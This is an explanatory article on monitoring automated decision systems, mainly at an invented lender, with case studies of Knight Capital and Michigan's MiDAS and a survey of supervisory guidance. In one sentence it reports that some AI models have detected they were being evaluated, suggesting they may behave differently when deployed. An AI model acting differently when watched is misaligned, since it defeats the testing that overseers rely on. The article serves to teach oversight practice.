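# Monitoring AI Systems That Make Decisions at Scale: What Data Scientists, Risk Managers, Compliance Officers and Executives Need to See

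## Automated decisions and the people who oversee them

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or triggers an action without a person deciding each case. Banks use such systems to approve loans and block suspicious card payments, insurers use them to pay or deny claims, and employers use them to screen job applications. Many contain an AI model, which is a mathematical function fitted to past examples. Others follow rules written by people. Monitoring means measuring a system and its effects once it is in use. Several professions share the work, partly because the person who notices a fault often cannot correct it.

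### From data to action

A hypothetical lender decides 50,000 loan applications a day automatically. Each decision begins with data from the application form, a credit history and perhaps some bank transactions. A model uses the data to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and a rule compares this score with a threshold. Depending on the result, the lender either pays out the loan or sends a refusal letter.

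The threshold depends on the lender's profits and losses, not on how the model works. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $600 and a defaulted loan costs it $9,400. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit from approving is 600(1 − p) − 9,400p, or 600 − 10,000p, which is positive only when p is below 6%. So the lender approves applicants who score under 6% and refuses the rest. If the lender's own borrowing costs then rise, so that a repaid loan earns $400 and a default costs $9,600, the break-even point drops to 4%. Applicants who score between 4% and 6% are now refused, even though the model and any measure of its accuracy are unchanged.

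Faults can also enter through the input data. Suppose a price-comparison site that supplies 15% of the lender's applications starts sending monthly income in the field meant for annual income. The model still computes its scores as designed, but these applicants now appear to earn a twelfth of their salary, and the lender refuses nearly all of them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid answers while its predictions or its fairness get worse.

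Decisions need monitoring as well as the model, because the model is usually a small part of the system that produces them. Naveed and colleagues include in that system the data pipelines, the computers, the application that uses the model's output, and the people who act on it. They divide it into five layers: data preparation, the model's own calculations, the steps of an AI agent if there is one, the computing infrastructure, and the business process at the end. They found no source that monitored all five layers, and eight that monitored four. A tool that an organisation buys to monitor its model probably covers only one or two.

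An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling tools or sending payments. It can reach the right final answer through an action that nobody authorised, so the people overseeing it need to monitor the intermediate steps as well as the result.

At the invented lender, a decision is wrong if a careful reviewer with the full file would reverse it. That differs from a decision that turned out badly, since a borrower can lose a job and default on a sound loan, and a reckless loan can be repaid in full. A case's confirmed outcome is what proves true of it, which may take many months to learn for a loan.

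The law also distinguishes between a score and a decision. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, automated decision-making means making decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, with no meaningful human involvement. In the ICO's insurance example, a company that scores how risky a customer is has only profiled that person. It makes an automated decision when the score sets the customer's premium without meaningful human involvement.

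### How much is left to a person

Systems differ in how much they leave to people. Some only give advice, such as a navigation app that proposes a route the driver can take or ignore. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, as when an email program drafts a reply but the writer must press "send". With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene watches it, like the attendant who oversees a row of self-service tills in a supermarket. Under full automation, nobody watches the system, as when a spam filter diverts a message and the recipient may never learn that it came. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises guidance from US bank supervisors that uses the two "loop" terms in the same way ("super intelligence"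 is the supervisors' term for AI).

If the lender's duty analyst can see refusals rising on a chart but has no practical way to pause them, there is no human on the loop, even if the organisation chart names one.

A tool meant to advise people can also end up making the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that many employers described their recruitment tools to the ICO as decision support, while the regulator's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. For example, if a recruiter opens only the twenty applications that the software ranked highest, the software has decided all the others. How often people depart from the system's output, and whether they have the time and information to do so, is a better guide to human involvement than the tool's label.

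This applies to simple and advanced software alike. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

### Who can change what

The business owner of a system is the manager responsible for the product it supports. At the lender, that manager can move the threshold, narrow the range of loans on offer or suspend automatic lending. Data scientists can retrain or replace the model, and engineers can repair a data feed or return the software to an earlier version. Neither group should move the threshold on its own, since that changes who gets credit.

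Human reviewers work on one case at a time. They can override the system by changing a decision it made or proposed, and they see details that no summary includes, such as a payslip that contradicts the income field. They usually can't do anything about the same error in the next thousand applications.

Risk managers set limits on loss and harm, and can require action when a measure crosses one. Compliance officers can insist on a different refusal letter, or bar data from the model because the law forbids its use. Internal auditors examine everyone else's work and report on it, but change nothing directly. Executives control budgets and staff, and can overrule a business owner who wants to keep a faulty system running. The board decides how much risk the lender accepts.

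Regulators and applicants provide oversight from outside the lender. Regulators can, within their legal powers, demand records, order changes and impose penalties. Applicants can dispute a refusal or correct their data, and they know what they really earn, which the lender does not. Forty complaints in one morning from users of the same comparison site might expose the income error before any statistical test did. But applicants complain only if they know they can and it isn't too much trouble, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the decisions are sound.

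### The three lines

Organisations commonly divide these duties using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a revised version, written mainly for boards, replaced the earlier position paper on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure.

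The first line runs the operation and is responsible for its risks. The second line provides expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent opinion on whether the other two are doing their jobs. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies this scheme to AI, with the department that develops and operates the system as the first line, the risk management department as the second, and internal audit as the third. At the lender, this puts the business owner, data scientists, engineers and human reviewers in the first line, and risk managers and compliance officers in the second.

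In its earlier position paper, the IIA described the lines as roles rather than departments. All of them operate at once, and one team, or even one person, may hold duties in both the first and the second. This may be unavoidable at a small lender, but it means that somebody ends up challenging their own work. The IIA also conceded that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Internal audit, in contrast, makes no management decisions, declines to give assurance on anything it recently ran itself, and answers to the board, which hires and dismisses its head.

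*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that auditors could examine an AI system's model and the data behind it, the system's impact on people, or the company's governance. They could also engage a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a system to find risks the first two lines of defense missed. For large companies, the paper recommends adding AI specialists to the existing audit team rather than setting up a separate one.

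The three lines model allocates duties, but a company can assign every one of them and still miss a fault for weeks. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* expects audit committees to examine whether the three lines work in practice.

### What there is to monitor

Before release, the lender's data scientists can test a model without harming anyone by using old applications whose outcomes they already know. The test can't include next year's applicants, the comparison site's mistake, or the habits that reviewers will fall into after a month of agreeing with the score. Monitoring covers those, but confirmed outcomes come late, and they never come for people the lender refused, because those people had no loan to repay. Among other things, monitoring looks for drift, a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to outcomes.

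*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why testing falls short. Many AI systems give varying outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It mainly covers generative AI, which produces text or images, but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI, such as the lender's scoring model.

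To make it, NIST staff held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside specialists, and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in all. The staff also reviewed the literature, expanding an initial set of 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, revising a draft set of categories that the attendees had criticised. The result is an orderly account of what specialists worry about, but it doesn't establish which kinds of monitoring catch faults.

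Six categories came out of this. Rao and colleagues do not assign them to roles; "Who should do monitoring?" was one of the questions that attendees left open. For the lender, a reasonable assignment would be this:

| Category | The question in NIST AI 800-4 | An example at the lender | Role most concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do borrowers default about as often as their scores predicted? | Data scientists |
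| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do any applications get lost between two computer systems? | Engineers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do reviewers understand a score well enough to disagree with it? | Human reviewers |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Have fraudsters learned which false entries win approval? | Risk managers, with security engineers |
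| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does each refusal letter give the true reasons? | Compliance officers |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Has credit dried up in particular towns? | Executives and board |

The business owner has a stake in every row, and the rows overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The income error begins in a data feed, which is an engineer's responsibility. It then distorts the scores, which are a data scientist's. Once the lender has sent out letters giving "insufficient income" as the reason, the error is also the compliance officer's problem. Each of the three could see part of the problem and reasonably assume that one of the others was dealing with it.

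### Six stages, from definition to response

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. We can follow the income error through all six.

Defining means deciding what to measure and what counts as normal. The lender's staff choose the approval rate as one measure, take last quarter's 60% as the baseline, and set limits at 56% and 64%. Observing means collecting the evidence, in this case by counting approvals and refusals as they happen. Detecting means judging whether that evidence is normal. On the day of the error, almost none of the 15% of applications that come from the comparison site are approved, so the overall rate falls to 51% (60% of the remaining 85%) and the software flags a breach of the lower limit.

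A flag may not indicate a fault, since the approval rate might have fallen because weaker applicants applied. Notification brings the flag to someone's attention, either through an alert sent to the person on duty or through a report or dashboard, which works only if somebody looks at it. Analysis means looking for the cause and judging the severity. The duty analyst splits the refusals by source, sees that nearly all the extra ones come from one site, opens a few files and finds annual salaries listed as $3,000. Response means changing something, so an alert alone doesn't count. In this case, engineers block the feed and correct the field, and reviewers reopen the refusals.

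Software now does most of the observing, detecting and notifying. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the defining, analysing and responding. Only nine of the 78 approaches and tools they reviewed had been evaluated in live production. The comparison site sends the lender 7,500 applications a day, of which 4,500 would normally succeed. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, every hour between the alert and the repair means about 190 more people are refused a loan because of a misread salary.

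## Why speed and volume defeat case-by-case checking

The analyst at the invented lender caught the comparison-site error within a day. A smaller fault can do more damage if it lasts longer. Exposure is the harm or loss that builds up between the start of a fault and the moment somebody stops it. Counted in decisions, it is a simple product:

*extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in error rate × days until stopped*

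Suppose that 2% of the lender's 50,000 daily decisions, or 1,000, are wrong even when everything works. Then a credit bureau's data feed breaks and starts returning blank account histories for customers of one bank, who make up 5% of applicants. The model scores a blank history as a high risk, so the lender refuses nearly all 2,500 of these people each day, including about 1,500 whom it would normally approve. The error rate rises from 2% to about 5%. If the lender takes 30 days to find the fault, it makes about 45,000 extra wrong decisions, compared with 1,500 if it takes one day.

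Thirty days is not far-fetched. The fault lowers the overall approval rate from 60% to 57%, and the lender set its alert at 56%.

The formula assumes that the error rate jumps at once and stays there. If it climbed steadily from 2% to 5% over the same 30 days, the total would be about half as large, but a gradual rise is harder to notice and might continue for longer. The formula also counts every wrong decision equally, however much it harms the applicant.

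Monitoring mostly affects the last of the three factors, the time until the fault stops. The lender bought the system for its volume, and nobody knows in advance how bad the next fault will be. The time is easier to shorten, and it includes the time people spend noticing the fault, agreeing on its cause and getting permission to act.

### What it would take to check everything

The lender could instead have a person check every decision. At six minutes each, a day's 50,000 decisions would take 5,000 hours to check, or eight hours each for 625 reviewers. If the system runs seven days a week and the reviewers work five, the lender needs 875 of them. A new decision would arrive every 1.7 seconds, and if the reviewers fell behind, applicants would wait and the lender would lose the speed it paid for.

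Even 625 reviewers could miss the broken feed. Each reviewer checks 80 files a day and normally finds one or two wrong decisions. During the fault, the average rises to four. A reviewer who corrects all four has little reason to suspect that 624 colleagues are correcting the same mistake. This also assumes that reviewers stay alert when 49 out of 50 files normally have nothing wrong with them. Somebody has to add up the corrections and look for a pattern, but a sample is enough for that. In a random sample of 500 files, which about six reviewers could check in a day, the expected number of wrong decisions would rise from 10 to 25.

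### What single files don't reveal

Human loan officers make different mistakes. One misreads bank statements and another is too hard on the self-employed, so a manager who compares their refusal rates has a chance of spotting both. The automated lender applies one model and one rule, so every customer of the affected bank gets the same wrong answer, and there are no decisions from a second officer to compare it with. If the lender's errors were independent of one another, the daily total would stay within about 60 of the usual 1,000 on 19 days out of 20, whereas a single shared fault adds 1,500 to that total.

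The lender's decisions also shape the data it later learns from, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. During the fault, the lender makes 28,500 loans a day instead of 30,000, and those borrowers default about as often as their scores predicted, so a data scientist who compares predictions with outcomes sees nothing wrong with the model. When the team later retrains the model on that year's loans, one month of the data contains almost no customers of the affected bank. The lender could fill such gaps by deliberately lending to a few people its model would refuse, but that costs money. With the $600 profit and $9,400 loss used earlier, a loan to someone with a 10% chance of default loses $400 on average.

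Complaints don't reliably reveal the fault either. Suppose 1% of refused applicants complain. On a normal day, the lender refuses 20,000 people and receives 200 complaints. The fault raises that to 215, but chance alone commonly moves the daily count by about 14 in either direction. The people affected can't know that the same thing happened to 1,500 others that day.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

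Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran it, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. When orders with that setting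 reached the eighth server, it started Power Peg, which kept sending out new orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. A reviewer spending six minutes on each trade would have checked seven in that time.

The customers' orders were correct and the fault arose after they entered the router, so checking the orders would not have helped. Comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it would have exposed the problem almost immediately, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no such control.

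Knight's staff received warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The screen they were watching did not display limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

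The technology team then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

### MiDAS: 22 months

A much slower failure took place in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide automatically whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently.

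The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 for those who used paper, received a finding of intentional fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same finding even when the person denied any intent to deceive. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It usually issued its findings at night, then sent demands for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules that the agency had written.

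Many people didn't answer the agency's questionnaires because they had stopped claiming benefits long before. The lead plaintiff last collected benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. A year later it charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she no longer wanted anything from it. Another claimant told the agency he had missed its messages because he no longer used his online account, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency seized his tax refunds, then reversed its decision and returned the money. The ruling allowed his claim for damages to proceed but did not decide whether it was true.

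Michigan's auditor general counted 60,324 fraud findings by the end of March 2015, according to a report quoted in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016). The auditors examined 60 of them. In 46, the claimant had not replied to the agency's questions, and the agency had not warned that not replying would count as fraud.

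The fullest count of errors comes from the agency's own review, which its parent department published as *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

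The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the value of human review. Staff could also apply the same decision rules as the software and repeat its mistake.

Volume wasn't really the obstacle in Michigan either. The computer's 40,195 findings averaged about 60 a day. One person could have glanced at each for six minutes, and about eight people could have spent an hour on each. A consulting firm on the project had suggested that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The agency automated the decisions anyway, and the errors accumulated because it took 22 months to stop.

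MiDAS made these errors from the start, so comparing one month with the next might have shown nothing unusual, but a comparison with earlier years showed a large change. In May 2015 Luke Shaefer of the University of Michigan and Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, wrote to the US Department of Labor. Their memo, which Gerdes reproduces, identified the change from official statistics, so they didn't need to open 60,000 files. In 2014 the agency had recorded more than five times the usual number of fraud cases, although new claims for benefits were at a forty-year low. It attributed over a third of overpayments to fraud, up from about 10%.

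Appeals gave a weaker signal. According to the memo, people appealed 6.4 of every hundred agency decisions in 2014, down from an average of 8.4 over the previous two decades. The total was still large, and FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, though it had started to grow before MiDAS launched. The agency's accounts didn't reveal the problem, because each false finding added to what people apparently owed the state. This debt reached a record $56.9 million. Knight, by contrast, was losing its own money and knew within the hour that something was wrong.

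The agency's director received updates on the MiDAS project every week or two. According to the federal district court's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, she later testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with the system and that "it did what we thought it was to do". She ordered the automatic fraud decisions to stop around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The public did not learn how often the system was wrong until December 2016, when Michigan Public (2016) reported on an early, narrower review that put the error rate at 93%.

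The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. A separate $20 million settlement won final court approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The agency's supervisors did not have to pay damages in the federal case because an appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023).

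### When automation makes errors easier to correct

A loan officer who refuses someone out of prejudice or tiredness may leave no trace of the real reason, and finding one such case does little to help locate the others. Software that applies the same rule every time can record each use. Once the lender's analyst finds one blank account history, a search can list every other application with the same defect. Engineers can then repair the feed and rescore all 75,000 affected applications in an afternoon, compared with 7,500 hours to reopen them by hand.

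This works if the lender kept the data behind each decision and the version of the model that made it, and if it can obtain the missing histories. The system also has to be consistent, because if its outputs vary for the same input, one bad answer may not help the lender find the rest. Somebody also has to find the first case, since the lender can't run a useful search on day 29 if nobody yet knows what to search for.

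Correction also depends on whether the harm can be undone. The lender can offer the 45,000 people a loan a month late, but some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or given up whatever they needed the money for. The SEC was able to reconstruct the morning in detail from Knight's records, but the firm still lost the $460 million. Its trades also moved share prices, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

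Michigan's records did help. MiDAS marked each automatic step "batch", and the agency could go back through tens of thousands of cases. But it finished that review two years after it switched off the automatic decisions, and people could still misread the records. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, although the steps were marked "batch" and had taken place within seconds of each other, late in the evening. The agency reconsidered her case in October 2016 and posted her a new decision, but the letter came back as undeliverable.

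## Listing automated decisions and ranking them by consequence

The invented lender uses software to approve loans, screen applications for fraud, set credit limits, send refunds and choose which late payers to phone. Staff can't watch all of these systems equally closely, so they need a list of them, called an inventory, and an order of priority. If a system is missing from the list, the lender may first hear of a fault in it from the people it harmed.

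US banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three federal bank supervisors issued together in April 2026. A list of models alone would leave gaps at the lender. The lender uses one score both to approve loans and to set credit limits, and those two decisions can go wrong in different ways. The list would also omit the refund software, which contains no model. It makes more sense to list decisions and note the models, rules and data feeds behind each one. Then, when a credit bureau's feed breaks, an engineer can look up every decision that uses it.

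### What to record

Here is an entry for the software that returns money to borrowers who have overpaid:

| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Return overpayments to borrowers |
| Forbidden uses | Paying out loans; paying suppliers |
| Owner | The head of loan servicing, by name |
| Supplier | Built in-house; an outside company carries out the transfers |
| Data | Account balances; borrowers' bank details |
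| Permitted actions | Send money to the account on file |
| Human involvement | None before payment; a clerk reads a summary the next morning |
| Volume | 400 payments a day, averaging $250 |
| Fallback | Clerks send urgent refunds by hand and the rest wait |

The OCC suggests similar contents to its examiners. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also document who or what can start the system and when it calls for human review or suspension.

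Forbidden uses are easy to leave out of the list, but the Federal Reserve points out that even a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. The lender's score estimates whether a new applicant will default. The collections team might use it to decide which late payers to phone, but nobody has tested it for that.

The permitted actions should come from the software's access settings, not from a description of what it normally does. If the refund agent logs in with an account that can also change borrowers' bank details, the entry should list that action even if the agent has never taken it.

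The owner should be one person. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether a bank can name, without first making a phone call, the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Naming a committee or function would not pass.

For bought software, the entry should also record what the supplier will disclose and how it announces changes. Suppliers often keep their code, data or methods secret, but the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for banks to monitor whether a supplier's model remains accurate and fit for purpose.

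Each fallback should be listed with the number of decisions it can handle. For example, a lender with 50 loan officers who can each decide 80 applications a day can process 4,000 a day manually, or 8% of its normal load. Its realistic fallback is therefore an earlier version of the model or a pause in lending.

### Finding the systems nobody listed

Asking managers what they have automated is a reasonable start, but they will leave out whatever they have forgotten or don't think of as automation, and they may leave out tools they bought without permission. Tyche Consulting, which sells technology advice to financial firms, says middle managers at regional and community banks are adopting off-the-shelf AI tools, often without approval from IT or compliance. This is plausible, but Tyche gives no count and has an interest in describing the problem that way. *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*,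 from the accounting firm BNN, puts finding out where an institution uses AI ahead of trying to govern it.

A better method is to work backwards from effects. The lender's staff can list everything that reaches a customer, such as letters, payments and account changes, and ask what decided each one. Suppose the lender posts 20,400 refusal letters in a day, but its loan system made only 20,000 of those decisions. The other 400 come from fraud-screening software that rejects some applicants before the loan model scores them. No one had listed this software because the fraud team regarded it as a filter.

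Staff can also search purchase records and expense claims for software, and search access logs for programs that can write to customer accounts or move money. Comparing the results of two such searches gives a rough estimate of how many systems both missed. Suppose the purchase records show 40 automated systems and the access logs show 30, with 24 on both lists. The logs then include 24 of the 40 systems in the purchase records, or 60%. If they also include 60% of all systems, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two searches together found 46, so both missed about four. This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a system more likely to appear on the other. A free tool that an employee uses in a web browser may appear on neither, so the true number is probably higher.

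AI features inside bought software are harder to find because the supplier can add them after the purchase. For example, a supplier of collections software might release an update that sorts late payers by their predicted willingness to pay. A model would then influence which customers the lender phones, even though the lender hadn't bought or signed anything new. Someone at the lender has to read the supplier's release notes and check which features are on by default. The contract can also require the supplier to give notice before it adds or changes anything that scores or ranks customers.

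### What makes one system more dangerous than another

Five factors do most of the work in ranking.

- **Consequence** is the harm one wrong decision can do. To estimate it, staff should imagine a bad but believable failure instead of an average day.
- **Reversibility** is how fully, and how soon, the lender can undo that harm. An employee can correct a typing error in a report, but a borrower may already have spent a mistaken payment.
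- **Autonomy** is how far the system can go before a person has a real chance to stop it.
- **Volume** is the number of decisions in a given time. It determines how fast the harm grows.
- **Who bears the harm** affects how soon the organisation will notice, which is partly why Knight Capital reacted so much faster than Michigan.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiners may also consider how sensitive the data is, how well people can explain the output, where the system came from, how much it is allowed to do, and which other systems depend on it.

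### Three systems at the lender

**Loan decisions.** A plausible failure is the broken credit bureau feed, which caused about 1,500 extra wrong refusals a day. Each refusal can leave an applicant without a car or with a more expensive loan. The lender can undo part of the harm by offering the loan later. No one sees a decision before it takes effect, and applicants bear most of the harm.

**The refund agent** follows a fixed rule and sends back whatever a borrower has overpaid. If an upgrade to the lender's accounts system switches balances to cents and the agent still reads them as dollars, a $250 refund becomes $25,000. Over a day's 400 payments, the agent sends out $10 million instead of $100,000, and the clerk doesn't see the summary until the next morning. The lender then has to ask 400 people to return the money. The lender bears most of the loss, but borrowers who spent the money in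 good faith now owe it back.

**The drafting model** is an advanced language model that writes first drafts of meeting notes and internal reports, about 2,000 a day. It can't send email or open customer records, and an employee has to read each draft and decide what to do with it. The plausible failure is an invented figure that the employee doesn't notice. Usually someone can correct the document later, but an invented default rate in a paper proposing a new approval threshold would be much worse, because the threshold affects 50,000 decisions a day. The inventory should forbid using the model as a source of figures for credit policy.

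Scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the systems compare as follows:

| Factor | Loan decisions | Refund agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of one error | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Volume | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm to people outside the lender | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 6 |

Total scores alone shouldn't determine which controls the lender applies. If it reserved its strictest controls for scores of 12 or more, the refund agent would not get them, because its low volume offsets the size of each loss. Yet the agent could lose $9.9 million before anyone checked.

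A risk tier is a class of systems that receive the same intensity of control because their failure would have similar consequences. The lender could define its tiers in words:

- **Tier 1:** a failure could do serious harm before a person would normally step in.
- **Tier 2:** a failure could do serious harm, but a person checks each output first, or the lender can fully reverse the effects.
- **Tier 3:** a failure would probably do only minor harm.

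Loan decisions and the refund agent belong in Tier 1, and the drafting model in Tier 3. The lender should record the reason for each placement, because two systems in the same tier can need different monitoring. The refund agent needs a check on the amounts it sends, but that check would not help applicants who were wrongly refused loans. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives a financial example of classes that are too broad. In the early 2000s, markets and regulators treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a complicated security built from mortgages.

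After ranking the refund agent, the lender might add a limit that blocks any payment over $1,000. During the fault, which multiplies refunds by a hundred, only borrowers owed $10 or less would then be paid. Even so, the agent should probably stay in its tier. Knight Capital also had a limit, and it blocked nothing. If the lender relaxes its oversight because of the limit, people may stop testing it. It is safer to rank a system as if its main safeguard had failed, and to include that safeguard among the controls the tier requires.

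### Why sophistication is a poor guide

How advanced a system is doesn't determine how consequential its decisions are. If the lender ranked these systems by how advanced they are, the drafting model would come first and the refund agent last. The OCC makes the same point with a similar pair of systems, and neither Michigan's software nor the old function behind Knight's losses was advanced.

Complexity still matters because a complicated model can be harder to test and its failures harder to predict, which makes the "believable failure" that the ranking is based on less certain. In the Federal Reserve's guidance, a model's inherent risk grows with its complexity and with the number of assumptions behind it. The drafting model's complexity is a good reason to test it more widely, but it doesn't make an invented figure in meeting notes as harmful as a $25,000 refund.

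### When to rank again

A tier reflects how people currently use a system, so it can become outdated even if the software stays the same. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after material changes. At the lender, material changes would include a new permission, a new group of customers, a new supplier or model, the removal of a human check, or a large rise in volume.

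The drafting model could change tiers quickly. If the supplier adds a button that sends drafts directly to customers and the complaints team starts using it, the model belongs in Tier 2, because its mistakes can now reach customers even though its writing is no better or worse. If the team later lets it send routine replies without anyone reading them first, it may belong in Tier 1.

Even low-ranked systems need some attention for this reason. The Federal Reserve describes a light approach for models that a bank considers immaterial, in which the bank identifies them, then monitors their performance and the conditions that might make them material. The lender could write such a condition into each entry, for example "rank again if this system gains access to customer email".

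### How supervisors rank systems

The main US guidance on bank models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, until SR 26-2 replaced it on April 17, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same new guidance. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

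SR 26-2 ranks a model by its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. The lender's score is material on both grounds. If the average loan is $10,000, the score guides $300 million of lending a day. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. The guidance also calls for effective challenge, which means criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It asks banks to consider risk across models as well as for each model.

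The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it gives less prominence to harm to a refused applicant than to a loss on the bank's books. It also excludes generative AI, agentic AI and software that follows fixed rules without a statistical or economic theory. Of the lender's three systems, the guidance clearly covers only the loan score. The refund agent, which could lose $9.9 million overnight, is not covered because it contains no model as the guidance defines one.

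The OCC's framework of November 2026 covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC took the name "super intelligence" from an executive order and prepared the text with the help of AI before a person reviewed and approved it. The framework's sixteen components fall under six headings, which let examiners ask: what a system may do (purpose), what happens if it is wrong (risk), what prevents that (control), who is watching (oversight), how the bank would recover (resilience), and what evidence shows that the controls work (assurance). Banks may classify systems by their potential consequences, how much authority people have handed over to them, and how closely people oversee them. The framework's risk tiers are only illustrations.

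State supervisors had acted two months earlier. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its framework on September 16, 2026, for use at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that the framework gives their examiners questions, documents to request and risk tiers. The framework also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, the states were making AI part of routine supervision (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026). The framework would be the most relevant of the US schemes if the invented lender held a state licence but no bank charter.

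Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments and ranks systems mainly by their effects on people. A department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate, short-term and probably reversible. Level III effects are high, lasting and difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high, permanent and irreversible. Strong safeguards lower the score, which can move a system near a boundary down a level.

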